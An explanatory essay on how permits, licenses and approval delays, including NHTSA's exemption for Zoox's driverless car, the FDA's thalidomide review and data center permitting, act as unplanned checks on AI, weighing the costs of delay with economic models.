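# Permits, licenses and approval delays as unplanned checks on advanced AI

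## What does it mean for a permit or license to act as an accidental check on AI?

Governments require people and companies to get permission before doing certain things, such as constructing a building, practicing medicine, selling a drug or putting an unusual car on the road. Legislatures and agencies wrote most of these requirements with other dangers in mind, before anyone sold AI products, but some AI products now have to meet them. An accidental checkpoint is a procedure made for another purpose that in practice delays, places conditions on or stops a use of AI. People disagree about whether such checkpoints provide oversight of AI or only delay it. Nearly all of the well-documented cases are American.

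Federal car-safety standards became an accidental check on Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon owns. On August 22, 2025, Zoox asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, to exempt its driverless car from parts of eight standards. The Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026) lists them, including those on windshield defrosting, wipers, rear visibility and brakes. The brake standard requires a pedal, which the Zoox car lacks because no human drives it. NHTSA published the request in March 2026, took comments until April 10, and granted it on July 30, a little over eleven months after Zoox applied. NHTSA's grant notice (2026) lets the company deploy the car commercially for two years. *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light* (Funk and O'Neil, 2026) quotes the agency's administrator,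 Jonathan Morrison, as saying that nobody who wrote a standard in the 1970s, 1980s or 1990s "had a crystal ball."

### Permits, licenses, certifications and approvals

A permit is official permission for a particular project or activity, such as building a data center or testing driverless cars. Zoox's exemption works as a permit. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) distinguishes two kinds. An agency issues a "specific permit" after gathering facts about one applicant's plan and deliberating over it, and tailors the permit to that plan. For a "general permit," the agency defines a broad category of activity in advance, without considering a particular applicant. Only a specific permit guarantees that an official looks at what a given AI company wants to do.

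A license is official permission for a person or company to practice a trade or profession. In the United States, 21.6% of workers held one in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. The share was 71.3% among healthcare practitioners and technicians and 59.8% in legal occupations, but 6.4% in computer and mathematical occupations. Licenses are therefore common in many of the jobs where people would like to use AI, but uncommon among the people who build it.

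Certification is a finding that a product or organization meets a stated standard. (The Bureau uses the word only for credentials that non-governmental bodies give to individuals.) A company can make this finding about its own products, as American carmakers do with their vehicles. Zoox certified its own in 2022 (Transport Topics, *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*), three years before it asked for its exemption.

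Under approval regulation, the most demanding arrangement, nobody may sell or use a product until a regulator has reviewed evidence and approved it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to regulate AI this way, gives the standard American examples of the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves types of aircraft, and the Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs and medical devices.

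All of these create friction, meaning the time, cost and effort that a procedure adds to an action, whether or not anyone intended it. A confusing form adds friction even when no formal approval is required.

### What a procedure does to an applicant

Red tape has at least four effects, and an accidental checkpoint may have one of them without the others.

The simplest way a permit can check AI is by making the applicant wait. The delay adds to what people know only if someone uses the time to learn, and whether it is worth its economic cost is a separate question.

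A procedure can also screen out weak applicants before an official reads any applications, simply because applying takes a lot of work. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), from security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, describes a case where AI removed that work. In 2023, the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking new submissions because AI had generated so many of them. The magazine had relied on the difficulty of writing a story to limit submissions, though nobody had designed that difficulty as a filter. Engineering studies and legal fees reduce the number of permit applications in much the same way. They are a crude filter because they favor applicants with money and patience, who may not be the ones with sound projects.

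A permit process can also act as a check through information and refusal, which are closely linked. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models this link. In the model, a firm has a product of uncertain quality, *x*. The firm's private estimate of *x* is either high or low, and the regulator does not know which. The firm can submit the product, withdraw it, or pay for a trial whose result both sides see. It can run at most two trials. If the regulator approves the product, the firm receives *x* and the regulator receives *x* − *k*, where *k* is the minimum quality the regulator wants.

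As an invented example, suppose that the firm's estimate rests on the equivalent of ten past trials, with four successes for a good product and three for a poor one. Expected quality is then 0.40 or 0.30. If approval requires an expected quality of 0.41, neither product qualifies without testing. One success raises the good product to 5/11, or about 0.45, which is enough. The poor product rises only to 4/11, about 0.36, after one success and needs a second to reach 5/12, about 0.417. (In the full model the regulator must also guess which type of firm it faces, so it may still refuse approval.) Without the regulator, a firm that receives *x* on release has no reason to pay for either trial.

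The threat of refusal therefore leads applicants to produce the information. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that approval regulation gives users valuable knowledge about products even where it improves safety little or not at all. They extend the idea to licenses and permits, where an examination or an environmental impact test replaces the trial. They also caution that their model omits many costs of regulation, so it cannot by itself justify creating a new agency.

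That model assumes that the trials measure the quality people care about, and for AI much depends on this assumption. An accidental checkpoint can easily violate it. For example, if people worry about whether the software will notice a child, a trial that measures stopping distance will produce excellent information about the brakes but won't address that worry.

### Five conditions for oversight

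A procedure could have all four effects and still be poor oversight of AI. To work as oversight it has to meet five conditions:

1. **Reach:** it covers the system in question.
2. **Timing:** it acts before the harm.
3. **Scrutiny:** someone competent examines the relevant risk.
4. **Power to refuse:** that person can say no, or impose terms.
5. **Difficulty of avoidance:** the applicant cannot easily get around it.

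Strength on one condition does not make up for the absence of another. For example, a skilled examiner is no use if the application never arrives. Later sections apply the five conditions to data centers, clinical AI, driverless cars, legal services and the most capable general-purpose models. The Zoox case is a first example of how mixed the answers can be.

The federal approval requirement was a narrow check. Fully self-driving vehicles need no NHTSA approval if they have the required human controls (Insurance Journal, 2026). Zoox needed permission because its car lacked them. If the company had put the same driving software in a car with a steering wheel and pedals, it would not have needed this approval, even though most of the novelty and much of the risk are in the software.

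Whether a permit requirement takes effect early enough to act as a check depends on the harm in question. Zoox had been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025 under an earlier exemption for research and demonstration, and by its own count had carried more than half a million people before the decision on a new exemption. It needed the new exemption to charge for rides and expand its fleet. According to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), Zoox had 105 vehicles at the time of the decision and received permission for up to 5,000 over two years. The wait for that permission could keep thousands of flawed cars off the road, but it came too late to prevent harm from the first ones.

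Scrutiny is where the case looks weakest. In its ruling NHTSA wrote that no performance requirements exist for an automated system that replaces a human driver. It added that, in deciding on an exemption, it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance." As Axios reads this, the decision has to turn on the vehicle, for instance on whether it stops as quickly as a car with a brake pedal. The agency did not ignore the software. It asked Zoox for more information about the driving system and its operation, and received it. But it had no standard to hold the answers against. Peter Kurdock, general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, complained that there "really was no data behind the promises" in Zoox's application. (Zoox had asked for confidential treatment of parts of its materials, so outsiders were judging from redacted copies.)

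NHTSA could not demand a better automated driver as a condition of authorization, but it could refuse authorization, and it used that power to get terms. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, lists them. Zoox must keep trained remote assistants available at all times and must not operate in adverse weather. Every month it must report events such as lane departures, traffic citations and disengagements of the driving system. NHTSA can suspend or revoke the authorization, and can order every vehicle to stop if it finds an imminent safety risk. These terms may seem modest, but they are the best evidence in this case that an accidental checkpoint can provide some oversight.

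This kind of check looks easy to avoid, and may get easier. Tesla has not applied for an exemption for its driverless Cybercab. It is betting that the government will remove the rules blocking the car, and that Tesla can then certify the vehicle itself. NHTSA is already rewriting its standards for wipers, brakes, mirrors and other equipment. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says that once this is done, "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary." That would be a sensible update to some old hardware rules, but it would also remove the need for the kind of exemption that let NHTSA impose terms on Zoox's software. The agency is working with an industry consortium on performance standards for automated driving, but that is a three-year project, so there could be a period with neither exemption reviews nor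 new standards in place.

### The case for friction, and the case against it

Somebody who defends an accidental checkpoint is defending friction that nobody chose for the purpose. Is that ever reasonable? The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Levels of Friction*, offers a useful way to think about it. He places activities on a seven-step scale, numbered from zero:

- 0: automatic, the default, or heavily subsidized
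- 1: legal and everywhere, with minimal friction
- 2: available, but annoying to get
- 3: illegal or tricky, with some risk of trouble
- 4: illegal, and the authorities will try to stop you
- 5: the world will move to stop you
- 6: physically impossible

On this view, how hard something is to do in practice matters more than whether it is formally legal. Building a house is legal, but enough obstacles can push it to step 3 or even 4. A small change in difficulty can also change the nature of an activity. Mowshowitz's main example is sports gambling in America, which went from step 2 to step 1 when people could bet on their phones. Participation rose sharply, and he thinks the evidence now shows the change was a mistake. He would return sports gambling to step 2 but not prohibit it again.

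Some friction, he argues, is "load bearing", meaning that other arrangements depend on it. It may limit a destructive activity, or protect a generous offer, such as a returns policy, from people who would exploit it at scale. It may make a signal credible because the signal took effort to send, or ration something scarce, such as an employer's attention to job applications. He adds that people often miss another case, in which removing friction from one option but not its rivals tilts the choice between them. Zoox's exemption fits that last case rather well. A rule that delays a driverless car without a pedal, but not one with a pedal, steers companies toward a type of hardware for reasons that have little to do with how well either car drives.

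Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* that liberal democracies "operate on friction." Officials object, judges block orders, and administrators demand reasons, so political will turns into state action more slowly. He accepts "algocracy," his term for algorithms that support public administration within human institutions, but fears "algoarchy," in which people have lost the places where they could resist. Environmental permitting is one of his examples. An algorithm might speed up reviews and make them consistent, but it might also remove the discretion that lets an official respond to a community's informal concerns or to the cumulative effect of many projects. Keeping a nominal human in the loop would not satisfy him, because workers who sit in cubicles clicking "approve" provide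 only formal control.

Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, explains how part of this fear could come true. A leader who wants to turn an agency against political opponents must normally persuade many human officers to bend the rules and produce matching justifications, and any of them may refuse or leak. If the agency has switched to review by a language model, the leader inherits a more compliant reviewer. Officials can revise a submission until it passes, and so learn what separates a "pass" from a "flag". Peterson supports this with a formal model, which shows how it could happen but not how often it does.

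Livermore and Peterson's arguments apply only partly to permits for AI. Both writers want friction that restrains the state, whereas a permit requirement is the state restraining somebody else, and a slow permit office can be used to exercise arbitrary power as easily as to check it. Their narrower point that a procedure's value as a safeguard lies in people who can form a judgment and act on it does apply to permits, and it is close to the conditions of scrutiny and power to refuse. Neither writer supports slowness without such people.

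*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) acknowledges that AI can make an organization more efficient but less resilient. However, it argues that public bodies generally perform so far below what is possible that they can usually improve efficiency or resilience without sacrificing the other. If that is right, agencies could remove much of the existing friction without losing anything.

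Mowshowitz's first principle is that more friction is bad by default. He wants housing, clean energy, drug development and most uses of AI at step 1, with an exception for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) that might cause catastrophe. Where friction has to exist, he prefers the least wasteful kind, such as a tax rather than paperwork, because a tax transfers money to someone else while time spent on paperwork is lost.

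Friction also keeps out people who have a right to get through. William Gao (2026), in *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, calls friction a pillar of democracy but defends only some kinds of it. Language barriers shut citizens out of political debate and public services, and he welcomes the translation tools that the European Union and Canada use to lower them. The same objection applies to any permit or benefit that uses effort to limit who gets it. A disabled claimant with a good case may give up at the second form, while a large company can hire someone to fill in the paperwork, so a demanding application does not reliably select the people with the strongest claims, as it is meant to.

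## When is delay worth its cost?

A delay postpones a system's benefits but may expose a danger before it does any damage. Economists first worked out how to weigh the two in a debate about wilderness. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of land now or wait, when development can't be undone and later information may show that the land was worth more wild. They showed that a planner who ignores the chance of learning more will be too inclined to build. The option value of waiting is the value of being able to learn more before taking a step that is hard to reverse.

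Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, set out the argument using two periods. In an invented example of the same form, a dam would earn $10 million in the first period. In the second, it would either earn $100 million (probability 0.6) or do $80 million of net damage (probability 0.4), for an average of $28 million. A planner who expects to learn nothing would build now, because building now is worth $38 million on average and building later is worth $28 million.

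Suppose instead that the planner will learn which case holds before the second period. A planner who has waited will then build only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.6 × $100 million, or $60 million. The option value is $60 million minus $28 million, or $32 million, which equals the expected damage that waiting avoids. Waiting still costs the first period's $10 million, so it is better by $22 million. If the first period were worth $40 million, building at once would be better, even though nobody could undo it.

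Some permit law already reflects this reasoning. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, finds an implicit understanding of option value in the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study environmental effects before they act.

### A worked example

The same arithmetic applies to an AI system waiting for a permit. Suppose the system yields benefits of *B* a year if it is safe. With probability *p* it is harmful, and releasing it would cause a net loss of *L*. If it is harmful, a delay of *d* years reveals this with probability *q*.

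If the system is safe, the delay throws away *dB*, and this happens with probability 1 − *p*. If the system is harmful and the delay reveals it, society saves *L*, and this happens with probability *qp*. If the system is harmful and nobody notices, the loss comes anyway, only later. Delay therefore pays if

*qpL* > (1 − *p*)*dB*.

Let *B* be $100 million, *d* two years, *p* 5% and *L* $10 billion. The delay costs 0.95 × 2 × $100 million, or $190 million. If it has an even chance of revealing the harm (*q* = 0.5), its expected gain is $250 million, so it is worth the cost. If *q* is only 0.1, the expected gain is $50 million and the delay is not worth it. The delay breaks even at *q* = 0.38.

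If *q* is zero, the whole $190 million is wasted. A delay in which nobody learns anything is a pure loss, however dangerous the system is. Learning faster helps, because a six-month review costs a quarter as much as a two-year one and so breaks even at a *q* of about 0.1. If the chance of harm is 1% rather than 5%, a two-year delay isn't worth it even if the review is certain to discover the problem, since the delay costs $198 million and the discovery saves only $100 million.

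The formula ignores discounting and assumes that nobody can stop the harm after release. If the operator could switch the system off at the first sign of trouble, *L* would be much smaller and the case for waiting much weaker. The formula also ignores protective work. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) points out that slowing a technology down can allow time for safety research or new legal rules. If somebody did that work, the delay could be worthwhile even if nobody learned anything more about the risk.

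The most important omission for AI is probably rivals who do not wait. Suppose the harm would cross borders and a foreign competitor might cause it anyway. A country that delays its own system then gives up the full $190 million but prevents only part of the expected loss. In the example with *q* = 0.5, delay is no longer worth its cost once the competitor's chance of causing the same harm exceeds 24%.

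### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend the idea to a technology that every sector of the economy could adopt. It improves faster than the old technology, but a disaster may occur. If one does, it damages every sector that uses the new technology, in proportion to the technology's capability, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. Crucially, they assume that people learn about the risk at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology.

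On these assumptions, adoption should start in the sectors where damage would be smallest, spread slowly, and speed up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

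A better technology should sometimes spread more slowly, because it does more damage when it goes wrong and because, when the gains are growing quickly, a short delay takes away little of their total value. This holds only where the damage would exceed the benefits. In sectors with small damages, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

The figures of 40 or 60 years are not a timetable, since Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. Their result about the order of adoption seems more reliable. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early, and may adopt in the wrong order. A uniform tax slows every firm without changing that order, whereas a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors can change it. Accidental checkpoints don't select sectors by how dangerous they are. Zoox had to wait because its car lacked a brake pedal, and nobody had ranked driverless cars against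 other uses of AI.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence of harm arrives without anybody using the product. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning." In his alternative, "learning by doing," the chance of noticing a harm rises with the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but that with probability 0.4 it also does damage of 3 in each. A planner who adopts fully expects to lose 0.2 in the first period. But full adoption reveals whether the technology is harmful, and the planner can stop if it is. The option to continue if it is harmless has an expected value of 0.6 × 1, or 0.54 if the planner discounts the second period by a tenth. The total is +0.34, so the planner should adopt at once despite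 the expected initial loss. If the planner could not stop, the harmful case would lower the total by 0.72, to −0.38, and full adoption would be a mistake.

Gans compares first-period adoption with what a planner would choose if learning were impossible. An optimistic planner is one who expects the benefits to exceed the damage from the start.

| How people learn about harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
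|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic (but not too pessimistic) |
| In the lab | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Both kinds of learning probably apply to AI, for different harms. Gans accepts that pre-screening works for drugs and many physical products, but doubts that it works where people change their behavior in response to the product, as with a social media algorithm that looks harmless in a short test. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as further examples. However, a developer can test before release whether a model would help somebody build a weapon, and nobody should want to learn that from use.

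Fisher and Hanemann encountered the same disagreement over land development. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether a field holds oil, but botanists can study a forest's medicinal plants without clearing it. They wrote that it is an empirical question which case applies and how much development is needed to learn. If a few exploratory wells reveal nearly everything, the need to learn justifies drilling only those few. Gans reaches a similar conclusion in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), where he recommends small-scale experiments over a pause.

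Koh and Sanguanmoo put both kinds of learning into one model. They propose an "adaptive speed limit," a ceiling on how far a company may scale up a technology by a given date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company privately knows. The intuition rests on their assumption that the company is more willing to take risks than society is, so if it chooses to go slower than the limit, society should welcome that choice. Zoox's exemption is somewhat similar, since it caps the size of the fleet and lets NHTSA halt it if a serious risk appears.

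Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a lot from scaling them up. The absence of harm is the weaker reason, because on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions, three years without a disaster would lower a 20% risk of one only to about 18%.

### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

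The best-known American delay that proved worthwhile was in the review of thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe since about 1957. Merrell, the company with the American rights, applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in September 1960. FDA supervisors assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier, because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

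If the FDA did not object within 60 days, Merrell could start selling the drug. This was a form of deemed approval, in which an application counts as approved if the regulator misses its deadline. In recollections published by the FDA, Kelsey describes a reminder that came on the fifty-ninth day and says she understood that a drug had once slipped through. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* says Kelsey had to prove the drug unsafe to deny the application, but by her own account she could delay it just by showing that it was incomplete.

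Merrell had mistranslated some of the German material on thalidomide, the FDA's pharmacologist had questions about how well the body absorbed the drug, and many of the doctors' reports seemed to Kelsey to be testimonials. Merrell sent more data, which the reviewers also found inadequate. Early in 1961, Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for a long time. She asked Merrell for more proof of safety. She reasoned that if months of use could damage an adult's nerves, the drug might also harm a fetus, so she asked what was known about its use in pregnancy. Merrell was unwilling to run a study but offered to put a warning on the label.

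Merrell kept pushing for approval, and its representative called to ask for a release date in time for Christmas sales, according to Kelsey's memo of September 26, 1961, quoted in KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019). On November 30, Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug over a possible link to birth defects. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) puts the toll at more than 2,500 babies in Germany and 17 in the United States.

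Kelsey's requests had kept thalidomide off the American market for about a year after the first deadline. But the decisive evidence came from Europe, where pregnant women were taking the drug, and not from anything Merrell or the FDA did in that year. Kelsey had asked the right question, and she recalled being "very surprised" by the answer. The United States gained from waiting partly because the drug was already in use in Germany. If every country had held it back, finding the danger would have required the kind of study that Merrell would not run. Thalidomide is usually told as a story about caution, but it also supports Gans's point that some harms are discovered only through use.

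The check was also incomplete, because the approval rule controlled sales and Merrell could distribute thalidomide widely without selling it. The company had sent the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors, nominally for trials, and had told many of them not to worry much about keeping records. The FDA did not get the full list of doctors until April 1962. Kelsey said the agency linked ten of the American cases to these supplies.

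### The drug lag

News of the leak helped reformers break a deadlock over drug law that had lasted several years. In 1962, the U.S. Congress required companies to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe. Critics soon complained of a "drug lag," in which Americans waited longer for good medicines or never got them.

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, tried to measure the cost. According to Econlib, he found that effective new drugs fell from an average of 43 a year in the decade before the 1962 law to 16 a year in the decade after. Healthcare Economist quotes a summary of his conclusion that the requirement cost consumers, on balance, about as much as a 5–10% tax on all prescriptions. A 1985 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives a similar drop, from 50 new drugs a year in the late 1950s to 17 in the late 1960s. It also puts the cost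 of developing a new drug at about $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s.

These findings met resistance. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, describes a Senate hearing at which the presiding senator ended up shouting, but it also says the FDA had begun to concede that a lag existed. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, which is hostile to the FDA, reports the main reply from the agency's defenders, that protection from unsafe and ineffective drugs far outweighs the lag.

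There is good reason to doubt the exact figures, because comparing counts from before and after 1962 doesn't separate the law's effect from those of other changes in those years. Companies may have run out of easy discoveries, or become more careful after thalidomide without being told to. A simple count also doesn't measure the value of better evidence to doctors, which is the benefit Carpenter and colleagues emphasize in their model. But a fall of more than half is large, and it would be surprising if a much longer and more expensive process had played no part.

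Peltzman's estimate and the thalidomide story also conflict less than they seem to. Kelsey held up the drug under the old law, which required only evidence of safety. Peltzman measured the cost of the effectiveness requirement that Congress added afterward. One can think that Kelsey was right to delay the drug and that the 1962 law was too strict.

Regulators still have reason to err toward delay. The victims of a harmful drug are visible, while people who die because a drug never reached the market seldom know that it could have saved them. Kelsey received a presidential award for holding thalidomide back, and an official would probably not receive one for approving a drug promptly.

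The losses from delay were unusually visible in 2020. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines that year had "unprecedented net benefits" because it improved health and changed the course of the economy. In the terms of the worked example, *B* was enormous, so every month of delay meant a large loss. Mulligan adds a harm that the formula omits. Many people who cannot get an approved treatment turn to substitutes outside the FDA's jurisdiction, which may be unsafe or useless. Holding an AI product in review could similarly lead its would-be users to choose one that no regulator examines.

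## Do building, power and environmental permits slow the growth of AI?

Companies train and run their largest AI models in data centers, which are warehouses full of specialized computers. A large one can draw more than 100 megawatts, about the average demand of 80,000 American homes. In the United States, its developer may need five kinds of permits. These mostly protect neighbors, air, water and the power supply, and none requires anyone to examine an AI model. But a company that can't build data centers has less computing power, so these permits could slow many AI systems at once, whereas NHTSA and the FDA review one product at a time.

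### Five permissions

| Permission | Who decides | How long it takes | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City or county | Months to years | Noise, building height, traffic, land use |
| Air permit | Usually a state or local air agency | Up to a year by law for a major source | Emissions from generators and turbines |
| Water | Local utility, state agencies, sometimes the Army Corps of Engineers | Varies; up to a year for a state to certify a federal permit | Supply, discharges, wetlands |
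| Grid connection | Electric utility, under state and regional rules | Often several years | Whether the grid can carry the load, and who pays |
| Federal environmental review | The federal agency whose land, money or permit the project needs | One or two years by law | Environmental effects |

Developers usually pursue several of these at once, so the times overlap.

Local decisions have stopped some of the best-documented projects. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, an early count of contested projects, describes six that were blocked. Developers withdrew four of them under local pressure, and local authorities stopped the other two. Peculiar, Missouri, stopped one by removing data centers from its zoning ordinance.

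Zoning times are hard to predict because elected officials often have the last word. In Fort Worth, Texas, the zoning commission narrowly voted against a $750 million campus in July 2024, but the city council approved the zoning two months later. A $165 million project in Fairfax County, Virginia, was deferred indefinitely in November 2022 and won initial approval only in September 2024. Approval may not last, either. King George County, Virginia, approved a $6 billion Amazon project in December 2023, but a newly elected board voted four months later to reconsider the zoning.

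An air permit covers a data center's emergency diesel generators and any gas turbines that supply it day to day. Oil & Gas Watch's *Permitting 'reform' bill likely to accelerate construction of pipelines* (2026) counts at least 95 gas-fired power plants planned for data centers. *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued guidance in the summer of 2026 exempting "islanded" plants, which have no connection to the public grid, from rules on some pollutants that cause acid rain.

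A utility decides whether it can supply a project's cooling water, a state agency usually issues permits for discharges, and the Army Corps of Engineers issues permits for filling certain wetlands. When a project needs a federal permit of this kind, the Clean Water Act lets the state check the project against water-quality standards and reject it. *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that the EPA released a rule on December 2, 2026, that sharply limits this state oversight for pipelines, mines and other energy projects.

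A data center developer depends on a utility for its grid connection, and the utility may need separate approvals to build a substation and new lines. Powhatan County, Virginia, approved a $3 billion data center by a 3–2 vote in October 2024, but Dominion Energy still had to build the substation and lines, which opponents could also contest.

### Why many sites avoid federal review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies to projects that the federal government leads or that need federal land, money or permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) points out that NEPA does not apply to a project on private land that uses private money and needs only state and local approvals. Liu and colleagues report that the vast majority of data centers are on private land. A data center on private land can still trigger a review if, for example, it needs a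 federal wetlands permit.

Where NEPA applies, the agency first decides how much study the project needs. Some kinds of action are exempt from detailed review. Otherwise, the agency writes an environmental assessment if it expects no significant effects or doesn't know, and a full impact statement if it expects significant effects. The usual steps for an impact statement are a public notice, a round of comment on what to study, a draft with at least 45 days for comment, a final version, a 30-day wait and a decision (House Natural Resources Committee, 2025). Only a small percentage of federal actions need a full impact statement. In 2023, Congress set time limits of one year for an assessment and two years for an impact statement (Congressional Research Service, 2023).

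Lawsuits over environmental impact statements can take longer than the review itself. The majority on the House Natural Resources Committee (2024), which wanted to change the law, put the average length of these lawsuits at 4.2 years.

NEPA is also a weaker check than its reputation suggests. An agency has to study the damage a project would do, but it may then approve the project anyway. Finishing a review does not automatically grant or deny approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*.

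### Counting blocked projects

Most of the widely quoted totals for blocked and delayed data center projects come from Data Center Watch, which the AI intelligence company 10a Labs runs. Its researchers search local news, government filings, petitions and social media for opposition to large projects. They call a project "blocked" if local authorities deny it a permit or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition, and "delayed" if its schedule has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval.

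Data Center Watch's first report counted $18 billion of projects as blocked and $46 billion as delayed. Both totals depend on a few very large projects. One Arizona proposal, from the developer Tract, made up $14 billion of the blocked total. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 after residents fought the rezoning, but three months later announced a similar project nearby with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a nearby site as a separate project, so the original still counts as blocked.

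The delayed category is also loose. In March 2025 it still included the Powhatan County project, which the county had approved five months earlier. Data Center Watch itself warns that blaming delays only on opposition "oversimplifies a complex landscape," and the engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) notes that construction permitting or regulatory changes caused many of the delays.

Later totals are much larger. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports at least 75 blocked or delayed projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Active opposition groups grew from 396 to 833 over the same period, according to Fortune (2026).

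Data Center Watch's report on the second quarter of 2026 found that opposition had blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion from April to June. That was about half of the first quarter's dollar total, although headlines in September described growing resistance. Bloomberg published the second-quarter figures on September 21, and many outlets reported them that month. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) repeated them the next day and added that the 45 projects made up more than half of the large projects the group had begun tracking in the quarter. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) announced the full report and offered it for sale, which makes it harder for outsiders to check individual cases.

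The two quarters add up to 120 projects and $198 billion. Liu and colleagues, also citing Data Center Watch, give 106 projects for the half-year but the same $198 billion. Perhaps 14 projects appeared in both quarters and the half-year count includes them only once. If so, the dollar total may still include them twice.

A separate count by Heatmap Pro, a research service, covers cancellations only. Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) says that cancellations after local pushback set a record in the first quarter. For the third quarter, McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, gives an estimate of $64 billion in halted investment. (The match with the $64 billion in Data Center Watch's first report is a coincidence, since that report ended in March 2025.)

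Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* tracks about $3 trillion of investment in 3,146 American projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. The $198 billion of projects that ran into trouble in the first half of 2026 equals about 7% of that, which is a lot for six months when the plans cover five years. The comparison is rough, because the two lists may not include the same projects and developers will eventually build some of the delayed ones.

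### Ballots and moratoria

Opponents have since moved from fighting single projects to seeking general rules. On November 3, 2026, voters approved restrictions or bans in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to Oil & Gas Watch. Liu and colleagues report that at least 17 of the measures that passed were total bans. In polling cited by Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026), 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier.

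Statewide action is newer. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban early in 2026, and legislators proposed moratoria in 14 states that quarter. New York then became the first state to impose a moratorium, pausing new "hyperscale" (very large) data centers for a year. Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered a statewide pause on grid connections and an audit of projects. Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) named New Hampshire, Arizona, Kansas, Ohio and Oklahoma as states that could pause next.

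Some local governments now restrict data centers before anyone has applied to build one. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring towns, although it had received no proposal itself. Superior, Wisconsin, paused data centers for a year after Google proposed one across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Independence County, Arkansas, also had no specific proposal but banned them through 2031, citing its limited water supply.

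Data Center Watch says the temporary measures give officials time to write rules on noise, water, electricity and land use. Waiting is reasonable because it keeps a town's options open, and a huge building is hard to undo. But while they wait, officials learn about wells and power bills, which would help them very little in judging an AI model.

### Permits or transformers?

Many data centers would open late even without local opposition. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate found that developers planned to complete 140 projects that year, with a total demand of 16 gigawatts. It expected delays at 30% to 50% of them, or 5 to 8 gigawatts if the delayed projects are of average size. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints and shortages of grid equipment as causes alongside community opposition, so one can't attribute all the expected delays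 to permits.

The equipment shortage alone can delay a project by years. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a vendor blog post, reports waits of 128 to 144 weeks for power transformers and 45 to 80 weeks for switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits. A year of zoning hearings may therefore add no delay if the developer orders the transformer before they begin.

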